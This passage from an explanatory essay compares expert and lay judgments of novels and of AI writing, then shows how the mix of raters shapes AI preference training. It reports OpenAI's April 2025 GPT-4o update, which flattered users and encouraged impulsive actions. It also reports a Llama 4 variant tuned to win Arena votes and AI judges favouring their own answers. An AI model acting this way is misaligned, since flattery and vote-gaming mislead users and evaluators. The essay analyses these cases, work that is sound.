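|---|---|---|
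| All with a rating | 8,989 | 3.75 |
| By Norton Anthology authors | 401 | 3.74 |
| In the Penguin Classics series | 77 | 3.76 |
| By authors on college syllabuses | 477 | 3.78 |
| By Nobel laureates | 85 | 3.81 |
| National Book Award | 108 | 3.83 |
| Science fiction awards | 163 | 3.88 |
| Pulitzer Prize | 53 | 3.91 |
| Bestsellers | 139 | 3.94 |
| Romance awards* | 54 | 4.09 |

*All novels by the listed authors.

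According to the paper's abstract, works favoured by experts tend to score lower on Goodreads. The canonical novels do score lower than bestsellers and books on prize lists, but they score about the same as the collection as a whole. If individual novels' averages have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the Norton authors' 0.01 shortfall could easily be due to chance. The Pulitzer novels' 0.16 advantage is about four times its standard error.

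An average score for canonical novels is also less of a mark against them than it seems, because the collection's compilers favoured novels that many libraries held, which excluded most of the forgettable ones. *Good Books are Complex Matters* (2024), another paper on the same collection, notes that it includes Tolkien, Agatha Christie and other classic or popular writers whose books may not be on any of the expert lists. Canonical novels also have a wider audience. Novels by Norton and syllabus authors averaged five to eight times as many ratings as novels in the collection overall, and many of the raters probably had to read them at school. Compulsory reading should lower ratings for the same reason a prize does. Difficulty probably lowers them too, since older and more complex prose is harder for everyone to read.

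The Pulitzer result is compatible with Kovács and Sharkey's finding that winning lowers a book's ratings. They compared winners with runners-up, while Feldkamp and colleagues compared a list of both with thousands of other novels. A winner that started with a high enough rating can lose a quarter of a point and still finish above the average novel.

Feldkamp and colleagues also calculated correlations between the proxies, and found that prizes had little relationship with most of the others. These low correlations are partly a matter of arithmetic. When one variable records only whether a novel is on a list, its correlation with ratings depends on p, the share of novels that are on it:

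correlation = (difference in average rating / standard deviation) × √[p(1 − p)]

The Pulitzer list covers only about 0.6% of the novels. With the same assumed standard deviation, the correlation is (0.16 / 0.3) × √(0.006 × 0.994), or about 0.04. Even if Pulitzer novels scored one standard deviation higher than the rest, the correlation would be less than 0.08. The averages are therefore a better guide than the correlations to whether readers like what juries choose. Feldkamp and colleagues acknowledge that ratings could differ between the lists without producing a detectable correlation.

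The average can also hide how much readers disagree. James Joyce's *Ulysses* has a rating of 3.75, the same as the collection's average, yet few people would call it an average novel. A book would average 3.75 if three-quarters of its readers gave it four stars and the rest gave it three. It would also average 3.75 if half gave it five stars, a quarter gave it four and a quarter gave it one, but it would then have many more devoted admirers.

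After publishing *Measuring Literary Quality*, the Aarhus researchers addressed this problem in a paper on supposedly mediocre Goodreads scores. According to Aarhus University's summary, a middling average can indicate a controversial book or one that experts later recognise as important, so researchers should also look at the number of raters and how much they disagree. *Effects of Publicity and Complexity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and Nielbo, 2025) accordingly examines the whole distribution of a book's ratings.

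Even the distribution of ratings may not help someone choose a book much. *Are Some Books Better Than Others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2026) analysed 624,320 reviews and found that the average response to a professionally published book did not predict how much a random reader would enjoy it. Averages were more useful for films, where IMDb averages correlated at 0.49 with a single viewer's ratings. As with films, self-selection probably narrows the range of book ratings and makes them harder to predict.

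Across these proxies, readers and experts agree most consistently on which books belong to the canon. Anthology editors, teachers, Penguin and the Goodreads users who compile lists of classics favour many of the same authors, even though they choose for different reasons. Readers and juries agree more modestly that prize-listed novels are better than average, and libraries also stock those novels more widely. Readers and experts do not agree, however, that canonical novels deserve the most stars. Goodreads users can agree with professors when they name classics and with bestseller lists when they give ratings, so the question people answer seems to matter at least as much as whether they are experts. Romance shows this most clearly, because its award-winning authors have the highest Goodreads ratings of any group in the table, while the Dutch respondents considered romantic novels the least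 literary.

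## How trained and untrained readers judge writing by AI

Goodreads users choose their own books and often know a novel's reputation before they rate it, so their ratings can't show how much they would agree with experts about an unfamiliar page. Blind comparisons of AI and human writing avoid both problems because researchers choose the passages and hide who wrote them. In the most useful experiments, trained and untrained readers judge the same passages. These comparisons are also the closest evidence on how the two groups might judge an AI assistant, because readers pick the better of two texts, which is how AI companies collect much of their preference data. However, a useful email has to meet different standards from a literary passage.

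### Poems that readers could follow

An early and widely reported study tested only untrained readers. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky (born 1978). They used the first five poems it produced for each poet rather than picking the best. In one experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five by the poets and five by ChatGPT, on overall quality and 13 other measures, such as beauty and rhythm. The researchers told some participants that humans had written all the poems, others that AI had, and the rest nothing about who wrote them.

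The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and all five scored higher than all five human poems. If authorship made no difference, the chance of that ranking would be 1 in 252. The AI poems had a clear advantage on every quality except originality.

Participants who thought AI had written the poems rated them 0.8 points lower than participants who thought humans had, regardless of who actually wrote them. The label mattered almost as much as the authorship, much as a price tag can change how pleasant a wine seems. But the label can't explain why participants preferred the AI poems, because each participant received the same information about all ten poems. According to Nature Asia's press release, participants who were told nothing also preferred the AI poems.

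Porter and Machery think readers rated the AI poems higher partly because they were easier to understand. Their evidence comes from another experiment, in which 1,634 people guessed whether poems were by AI or a human and were right 46.6% of the time. When participants explained their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about human poems and 29 times about AI poems. Participants seem to have mistaken difficult human poems for incoherent AI ones.

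Participants' guesses about who wrote the poems agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for groups of raters) of 0.005. This figure does not measure whether they agreed about which poems were good.

The choice of poems probably helped ChatGPT. Porter and Machery left out each poet's ten most popular poems on the website they used. One of the human poems, T. S. Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript" from 1915, satirizes a newspaper that no longer exists and refers to a 17th-century French moralist. Someone reading it once for a survey is unlikely to get the joke. ChatGPT 3.5 is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence about the poems that newer models write.

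About 90% of the people in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less, so the study can't show whether experts would have disagreed. Davis (2024) reaches a negative verdict in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, but he is a computer scientist replying to a published paper, not a poetry expert judging poems in a blind test.

### The same passages, judged by writers and general readers

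*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared trained and untrained readers. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes, most of them studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA). The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each passage, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what the passage should contain.

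Three AI models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions. For each of 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on that author's complete works. This produced 150 pairs of human and prompted AI passages and 90 pairs of human and fine-tuned AI passages.

The same 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work. The lay judges were 516 college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited online. All the judges read pairs of passages without being told which passage was by AI. They chose the better-written one in each pair and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to a passage by the original author.

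| Comparison | Experts choosing AI | Lay readers choosing AI | Kappa among experts | Kappa among lay readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, writing quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI, closeness of style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness of style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The percentages for prompted AI are conversions of the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger than they are. If judges choose the AI passage with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1 − p), and the human passage's odds are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

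odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

Lay readers judging quality chose the fine-tuned AI passage over the human one 70% of the time. The odds of that choice are 0.70 / 0.30, and their square is about 5.4, which matches the paper's odds ratio of 5.42. Experts' odds ratios for prompted AI were 0.13 for quality and 0.16 for style, which Chakrabarty and colleagues describe as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing. But because these ratios are squared odds, experts chose the human passage only about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI one.

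Fine-tuning reduced the difference between experts and lay readers on writing quality from about 30 percentage points to 12. Experts switched to favouring AI writing, and lay readers, who had favoured it from the start, did so more strongly. The remaining difference between the groups is statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

Judges also preferred the AI passages to the human ones on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but this mostly reflects lay opinion. The author-level figures pool all the votes, and each pair in the fine-tuned comparison had 21 lay judges and only three experts.

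### Agreement within and between the groups

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute lay readers' very low kappas to diverse tastes. Carelessness could also lower agreement, but it can't explain why lay readers chose fine-tuned AI 70% of the time, because random choices would have pulled their preference towards 50%. The researchers also excluded people who rushed and people who used AI to write the required explanations of their choices.

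Averaging readers' scores makes up for much of their disagreement. If kappa is treated as a rough measure of one reader's reliability, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 19 lay readers a reliability of 0.62 when they judge the quality of writing by prompted AI, compared with 0.68 for three experts. About eight lay readers would be as reliable as one expert. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, argue that the experts' higher agreement shows the importance of recruiting them to judge writing. It does show that a small panel needs experts, but a large group of lay readers can also give a stable answer, though it may differ from the experts' answer.

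Experts mostly agreed on which pairs fine-tuned AI had won and which it had lost (kappa = 0.67), so the 58% figure doesn't reflect a close call on every pair. Lay readers preferred AI more strongly overall but agreed much less about which pairs it had won.

Neither paper reports how often experts and lay readers chose the same passage, but the majority votes in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper limit how often they could have. Their study has the same 28 experts, numbers of pairs and expert kappas as the other paper, so it is not an independent replication. Its lay group was smaller, with 131 readers, five of whom judged each pair.

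| AI passages | Pairs where most experts chose AI | Pairs where most lay readers chose AI | Possible agreement between the majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 17% | 56% | 27% to 61% |
| Fine-tuned | 62% | 69% | 31% to 93% |

With prompted AI, the majority of untrained readers and the majority of trained readers must have disagreed on at least 39% of the pairs, because the untrained majority chose the AI writing in 39% more of them. With fine-tuned AI, the two majorities could have agreed on anywhere from less than a third of the pairs to almost all of them.

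Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning. But the difference they measured, 6.7 percentage points across 90 pairs, has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, so it is compatible with the 12-point difference among individual judgments. The larger study is the better guide to whether a difference remains.

### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' minds

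Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed stylistic habits that experts dislike, such as clichés. They scored every passage with Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. It classified 97% of the prompted passages as AI, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more obviously artificial, while lay readers were no less likely to choose them.

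Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the relationship between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices, and all three stylistic features in the analysis together accounted for about 25%. According to the paper's abstract, the reversal occurred because fine-tuning removed such quirks, but most of the relationship remains unexplained.

Another possible reason is that experts recognised the prompted passages as AI and marked them down for it. The poetry study shows how much a belief about authorship can affect a rating, and writers may dislike AI more than most people do. If so, fine-tuning could have changed experts' preferences partly by making the AI passages harder to recognise. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, one was "pretty horrified" to have chosen AI passages and said she had thought she was better at recognising them. Asking judges to guess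 the author after each choice would help separate a dislike of clichés from a dislike of AI.

The experts had also written the human passages, which may have affected their preferences. They came from the same kind of writing programme and may have recognised techniques that their teachers had encouraged. An expert without that background, such as a newspaper critic or an editor of popular fiction, might have judged differently.

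### What each group rewards

Lay readers and experts gave different reasons for their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images worked. In one pair of passages, an expert preferred the one full of internet slang because it suited the main character. A lay reader had to reread that passage and chose the other for its simple language. Another lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for long sentences.

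These explanations fit Porter and Machery's view that inexperienced readers reward clarity. But people can't always say accurately why they prefer something, as the jam experiment that Postman cited suggests. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, instead inferred readers' priorities from their ratings. They used five existing collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Their method worked in these steps:

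1. Measure 17 features of each story with software, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotional tone.
2. For each reader, pair up stories that the reader scored differently.
3. Train a statistical model to predict which story in each pair the reader preferred, using only the differences in features.
4. Record how much the model relied on each feature.
5. Group readers whose models relied on similar features.

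The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to vocabulary, readability and the length and complexity of sentences. The second, mostly experts, gave more weight to the range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and changes in emotional tone. Creative writing students were divided between the two.

Lay readers preferred writing that was easy to read, but not necessarily writing with short sentences. In one collection, business students often preferred AI film synopses to human ones, even though the AI sentences were longer, averaging 28 words compared with 25. The AI synopses counted as more readable because the readability measure depends on the number of long words.

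Experts who rated synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron and by GPT-4 tended to prefer Pron's. His synopses were close to neutral in emotional tone, averaging 0.05, while GPT-4's were distinctly positive, at 0.78. His sentences also varied more in length, with a standard deviation of about 24 words compared with 17. But he used no more kinds of rhetorical device than GPT-4 did, so the variety of devices can't explain the experts' preference.

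Marco and colleagues argue that readers' different priorities help to explain why some studies find that people prefer AI writing and others find the opposite. Readers' preferences did vary greatly between the collections:

| Readers | AI writer | Human writer | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | A small model trained to write synopses | Authors of synopses in public film databases | 58% |
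| 10 creative writing students | 12 language models | Authors of five short stories | 23% |
| 6 literary experts | GPT-4 | Patricio Pron | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | Authors of stories in *The New Yorker* | 2% |

The table overstates the effect of expertise, because the human writing that experts compared with AI was also better. Most people would probably prefer a *New Yorker* story to one by GPT-3.5, while a plot summary from a film database is easier to beat. Combining the models also hides differences between them. The creative writing students preferred AI only 23% of the time across all 12 models, but on most criteria they scored GPT-4's writing higher on average than the human authors' writing.

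The same problem affects the two groups of readers. If Pron's synopses differ from GPT-4's mainly in emotional tone, a model of any reader who prefers his will rely on emotional tone, even if that reader cares about something the software didn't measure. The groups could partly reflect which stories people read. The creative writing students are some evidence against this, since they all judged stories from one collection but ended up in both groups.

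The students' agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.48. Agreement between experts and lay readers can't be calculated, because they rated different stories. Marco and colleagues' results are therefore best read as describing what each group may be responding to. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is much stronger evidence that the groups disagree.

### Longer texts and newer models

Short passages may make AI writing look better than it would in a whole book, because they hide problems with plot, repetition and consistency. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested longer texts by asking avid fiction readers to compare human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. The readers found it hard to tell which translation was by AI, but they still preferred the human ones. The quality of the AI translations also varied more within a book, which a 450-word sample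 could easily miss. But a translator starts with someone else's plot and characters, so the result may not apply to original fiction. The experiment also didn't compare experts with lay readers, and avid readers probably fall between the two.

A much larger test took place in 2026, when *The New York Times* published a blind quiz comparing AI and human passages. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI writing. The result was similar in the team's own study, where lay readers favoured prompted AI in 57% of choices. But the quiz-takers were volunteers, and an overall percentage can't show whether the experts among them disagreed with everyone else.

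These results don't show whether newer models have narrowed the divide between experts and lay readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon published their paper in 2026 but tested the same 2024 models as the earlier study, so the narrowing they found came from fine-tuning on particular authors, not from general progress in AI. Most people who ask an assistant for a story use a general model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a particular author. The results for prompted AI, where experts and lay readers disagreed most, are therefore more relevant to ordinary assistants, although a newer model might have fewer of the habits that experts disliked.

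## How the choice of raters enters an assistant's training

An AI company's preference data consist of choices that thousands of people made between two responses to the same request. Training on these choices teaches the assistant to give everyone the kind of answer those people preferred.

### From a choice to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely and the others less likely.

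People can't rate every response a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would choose. It gives each response a number, r, and this formula turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities match people's actual choices as closely as possible. If a share p of raters chose A, the best-fitting reward difference is ln[p / (1 − p)].

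### Mixing lay and expert raters

Suppose that 65% of lay raters prefer response A, but only 30% of experts do. If experts make a share w of the choices, the pooled preference for A is

0.65 × (1 − w) + 0.30 × w = 0.65 − 0.35w

This drops below 50% when w exceeds 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43. The reward model learns to score A higher if the share is below that threshold and B higher if it is above.

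| Expert share of choices (w) | Pooled preference for A | Reward difference (rA − rB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 0.47 |
| 0.43 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | −0.85 |

Recruiting a few experts therefore changes little. If experts make one choice in ten, A still wins comfortably, and a reward model trained without data on who made each choice cannot learn that experts mostly preferred B. To make B win without recruiting more experts, the developer would have to count each expert choice nearly seven times.

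The tipping point depends on how far apart the groups are and on which side of 50% each one falls. In the comparison of human writing with prompted AI, lay raters chose AI 57% of the time and experts chose it 27% of the time, so the tipping point would be an expert share of about 23%.

Experts' share of ordinary use can be well below that. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 583,043 prompts from people who do paid work for Scale, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. They inferred each person's profession from a résumé. Professionals in the relevant field wrote about 30% of the technology prompts, 11% of the health prompts and less than 4% of the legal ones. If people rated only answers to their own questions and had the preferences in the invented example, A would win in all three fields. Scale's contributors are not a random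 sample of the public, but lawyers probably don't make up 43% of the people who ask chatbots about the law.

### How 62% can become nearly 100%

An assistant trained on the 61.5% preference for response A may give A more than 61.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning favours the response with the highest reward, and A's reward is higher than B's, even if only slightly. Without a constraint, training would lead the assistant to give A every time.

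Developers often do restrain it, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If the assistant began by giving A and B equally often, and training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, it will end up giving A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is 1, this is the same as the reward model's formula, and the assistant reproduces the raters' 61.5%. When β is 0.1, the reward difference of 0.47 counts as 4.7, and the assistant gives A 99.1% of the time.

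With the weaker penalty, changing the expert share affects A's share much more near the tipping point than at the extremes. Reducing experts from 10% of the choices to none raises A's share only from 99.1% to 99.8%, while increasing them from 30% to 60% lowers it from 86% to 8%.

An assistant can write any number of responses, so training shapes its general habits more than particular sentences. If raters slightly favour flattery or bullet points, the assistant may learn to use them almost everywhere.

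How much this matters to users depends on why 65% of lay raters chose A. Each rater may have been unsure and would choose A about two times out of three. Or 35% of them may firmly prefer B, and will now almost never get it. If each person chooses only once, the preference data are the same in both cases. As with wine judges, asking the same people again would help distinguish the two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

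On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave users' approval more weight in training. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

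The update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

The arithmetic of mixed raters also applies to mixed signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.4 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.6 lower on the thumbs signal. The flattering reply wins once the thumbs signal has more than 40% of the total weight. A developer who crosses that threshold with a modest adjustment could see a large change in behaviour.

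Thumbs data also differ from comparisons between two responses. Users choose whether to click, as they do with online film ratings, and someone who clicks thumbs-up usually hasn't seen a franker alternative.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

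The episode is better evidence that short-term approval can miss something important than that experts or any other group would have caught it. The testers were model designers at OpenAI, not outside professionals, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. Some were more worried about tone and style. The account also includes no test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

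### Crowd votes and expert votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, provides the best-known crowd scores for AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which makes it a kind of blind tasting.

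In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described the site's first 240,000 votes, from about 90,000 users. They ranked the models with the same formula that reward models use, but gave a score to each model rather than each response. To check the votes' quality, they asked experts to judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

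Agreement between users and experts ranged from 73% to 83%, which Chiang and colleagues consider high. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles with both users and experts, so they would often have agreed by chance. Against Llama 2, for example, it won 81.2% of the users' votes and 89.4% of the first expert's. Two people voting at random at those rates would agree 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The chance figures below use this calculation, which ignores ties.

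| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges compared | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 1 | 73% | 75% |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83% | 71% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79% | 76% |

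Users and experts clearly agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the better model. They agreed much less about which head-to-head comparisons it had won, and in one case no more than chance would predict. Agreement about the better model is enough for a leaderboard, but a reward model has to learn which individual answers are better, so it needs more agreement about individual comparisons. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, and more votes won't correct an error that many users share.

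The students' advantage may have come more from the fact-checking than from expertise, and a lay rater with five minutes and a search engine might have done as well. AI researchers have used the word "expert" loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also counted 58 people as expert-level raters because most of them were graduate students.

In November 2025 the site, by then called LMArena, introduced a separate ranking based on the hardest prompts from expert users. A month later, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared it with the general ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, with 1460 and 1465 points, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 in the expert one. On the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, Opus would win about 49% of general battles against Grok and 65% of expert ones. Versions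 of GPT-4o also scored lower in the expert ranking, by 18 to 39 points.

This doesn't show that experts and other users would disagree about the same answer. According to a help page from Arena (2026), the expert ranking uses prompts that experts wrote, while the site's occupational rankings use prompts related to a profession. A model that is unusually good at hard problems would rise in the expert ranking even if everyone had the same standards. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking, and the others lost 9, as one would expect if difficulty mattered.

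In data from Scale, Gu and colleagues found that a person's profession helped to predict which model they preferred, even after controlling for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 battles over coding tasks, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. The overall effect seems small, though. The test statistic was 305, compared with about 209 if profession made no difference, and a slight difference is enough to produce that gap across around 108,000 battles. Engineers also tend to ask harder technical questions, so controlling for a broad topic doesn't make their prompts equivalent to other people's.

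A leaderboard based on votes also gives developers a reason to train for votes. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of its Llama 4 model customized "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. The site also tightened its rules in the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines votes with checks of factual accuracy. It gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, which Arena expects will keep inaccurate models from the top. If the weight works like the expert share in the earlier example, an inaccurate answer could still beat an accurate one, but only if more than two-thirds of voters preferred it (0.75 × 0.667 ≈ 0.50). Leading models seldom beat one another that often, so Arena's expectation seems reasonable for the top of the table, but a 25% weight may not be enough to stop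 a single persuasive falsehood from winning.

### Patients' questions and clinicians' marks

Medicine is a better place to look for real expertise. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated every model favourably, with little difference between them. Question by question, the relationship between the two groups' ratings depended on the chatbot. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged them more accurate and complete, but they trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians judged them more accurate.

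Fifteen raters are too few to establish either pattern, and the laypeople were about 25 on average, so they were probably healthier than most patients. Still, uniformly high ratings like these give a reward model almost nothing to learn from. Making people choose between two answers might reveal preferences that don't show up when they rate each answer separately, but it would not make those preferences better informed.

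People can even prefer AI's answers to a professional's. Lay participants in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) rated AI answers above therapists' answers on every measure, even when they correctly identified which was which. These ratings show how an answer comes across to its reader, and a comforting reply doesn't always help. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research by Singhal and colleagues in which physicians also preferred AI answers to those of other clinicians on most measures.

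A layperson might approve of a poor answer because they missed its flaw, or because they noticed the flaw and didn't mind. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) describes an experiment that can distinguish these explanations. About three laypeople read each of 90 AI replies to people seeking emotional support. They recorded which behaviours the reply contained and how helpful and desirable they found it, and the researchers compared their records with those of two experts. Such a comparison can measure sensitivity, the share of expert-confirmed behaviours that lay raters also detect.

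Sensitivity determines whether a bigger crowd would help. If each lay rater has a 70% chance of noticing a flaw, a majority of three will notice it 78% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will notice it 35% of the time, so voting makes detection worse.

### Experts' own disagreements

Expert labels contain noise too. HealthBench, a set of medical tests for AI that OpenAI released in 2025, includes physicians' judgments of whether a response meets a stated criterion, such as one about emergency referrals. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Most cases had two judges, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

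Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. The actual disagreement, 22.5%, is better than chance, but not by a great deal. This gives a kappa of about 0.36 (1 − 0.225 / 0.354), similar to the 0.41 for expert judges of the writing quality of prompted AI. If 0.36 is roughly the reliability of one physician's judgment, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.63.

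Differences in physicians' general leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians responding differently to particular cases and to random variation. This overstates the disagreement, because their statistical model has no term for how good each response was, so the 81.8% also includes differences in quality that physicians agreed about. The rate of disagreement suggests that disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the variation.

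Some of the disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Questions on which medical knowledge is uncertain produced no more disagreement than others. However, missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even with better questions.

Raters can agree more closely when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI models' answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. But like the Dutch novel readers, they were more consistent on some judgments than on others, and they agreed much less about how difficult the clinical questions were, with a score of 0.21 on a similar measure.

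Agreement was lower on larger pieces of work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI developed, professionals compared work by AI models with work by other professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers scored a preference for the AI's work as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. Average agreement was 70.8%, compared with about 50% expected by chance for evenly matched work.

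If every comparison had a right answer and experts made independent mistakes, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three experts about 92% of the time. Many comparisons probably have no single right answer, because the professionals also considered style and appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and was especially strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Presentation may sway experts too, or they may reasonably regard it as part of the job.

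Professionals' time is expensive, so researchers also use AI models as judges, though developers still have to decide whose judgments these models should imitate. Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with them less when judging OpenAI's stronger models. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no such favouritism in four medical tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, its best AI judge agreed with physicians 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time, but no model matched physicians on all five tasks in the study.

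### What developers disclose about their raters

The professionals behind OpenAI's GDPval test needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and the paper lists some of their former employers. HealthBench's physicians are anonymous, but their number is public. But both groups evaluated finished models, and the disclosures don't cover who supplied the preferences for training.

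OpenAI lists what its reward signals are meant to measure, including whether responses are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. It does not say who provides the primary signal, how many people do so, what instructions they follow or how much weight each signal has. Outsiders therefore can't work out the expert share, w, or tell whether a change in the assistant's behaviour came from new raters or new weights.

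Chiang and colleagues list 143 raters for 338,704 conversations in a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and 13,500 raters for OpenAssistant, a smaller open dataset. The Anthropic dataset averages almost 2,400 conversations per rater, so the lasting tastes of a few busy raters could noticeably affect it. Chiang and colleagues expected most of the users voting on Arena to be AI hobbyists and researchers.

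On 2 October 2026, Arena described a method for training image generators on 5 million of its users' votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of the resulting models reached second place in Arena's ranking. Because Arena's users supplied both the training data and the ranking, the result shows that the method can please those users, whose taste may differ from other people's.

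## Arguments for expert, lay and individual approval

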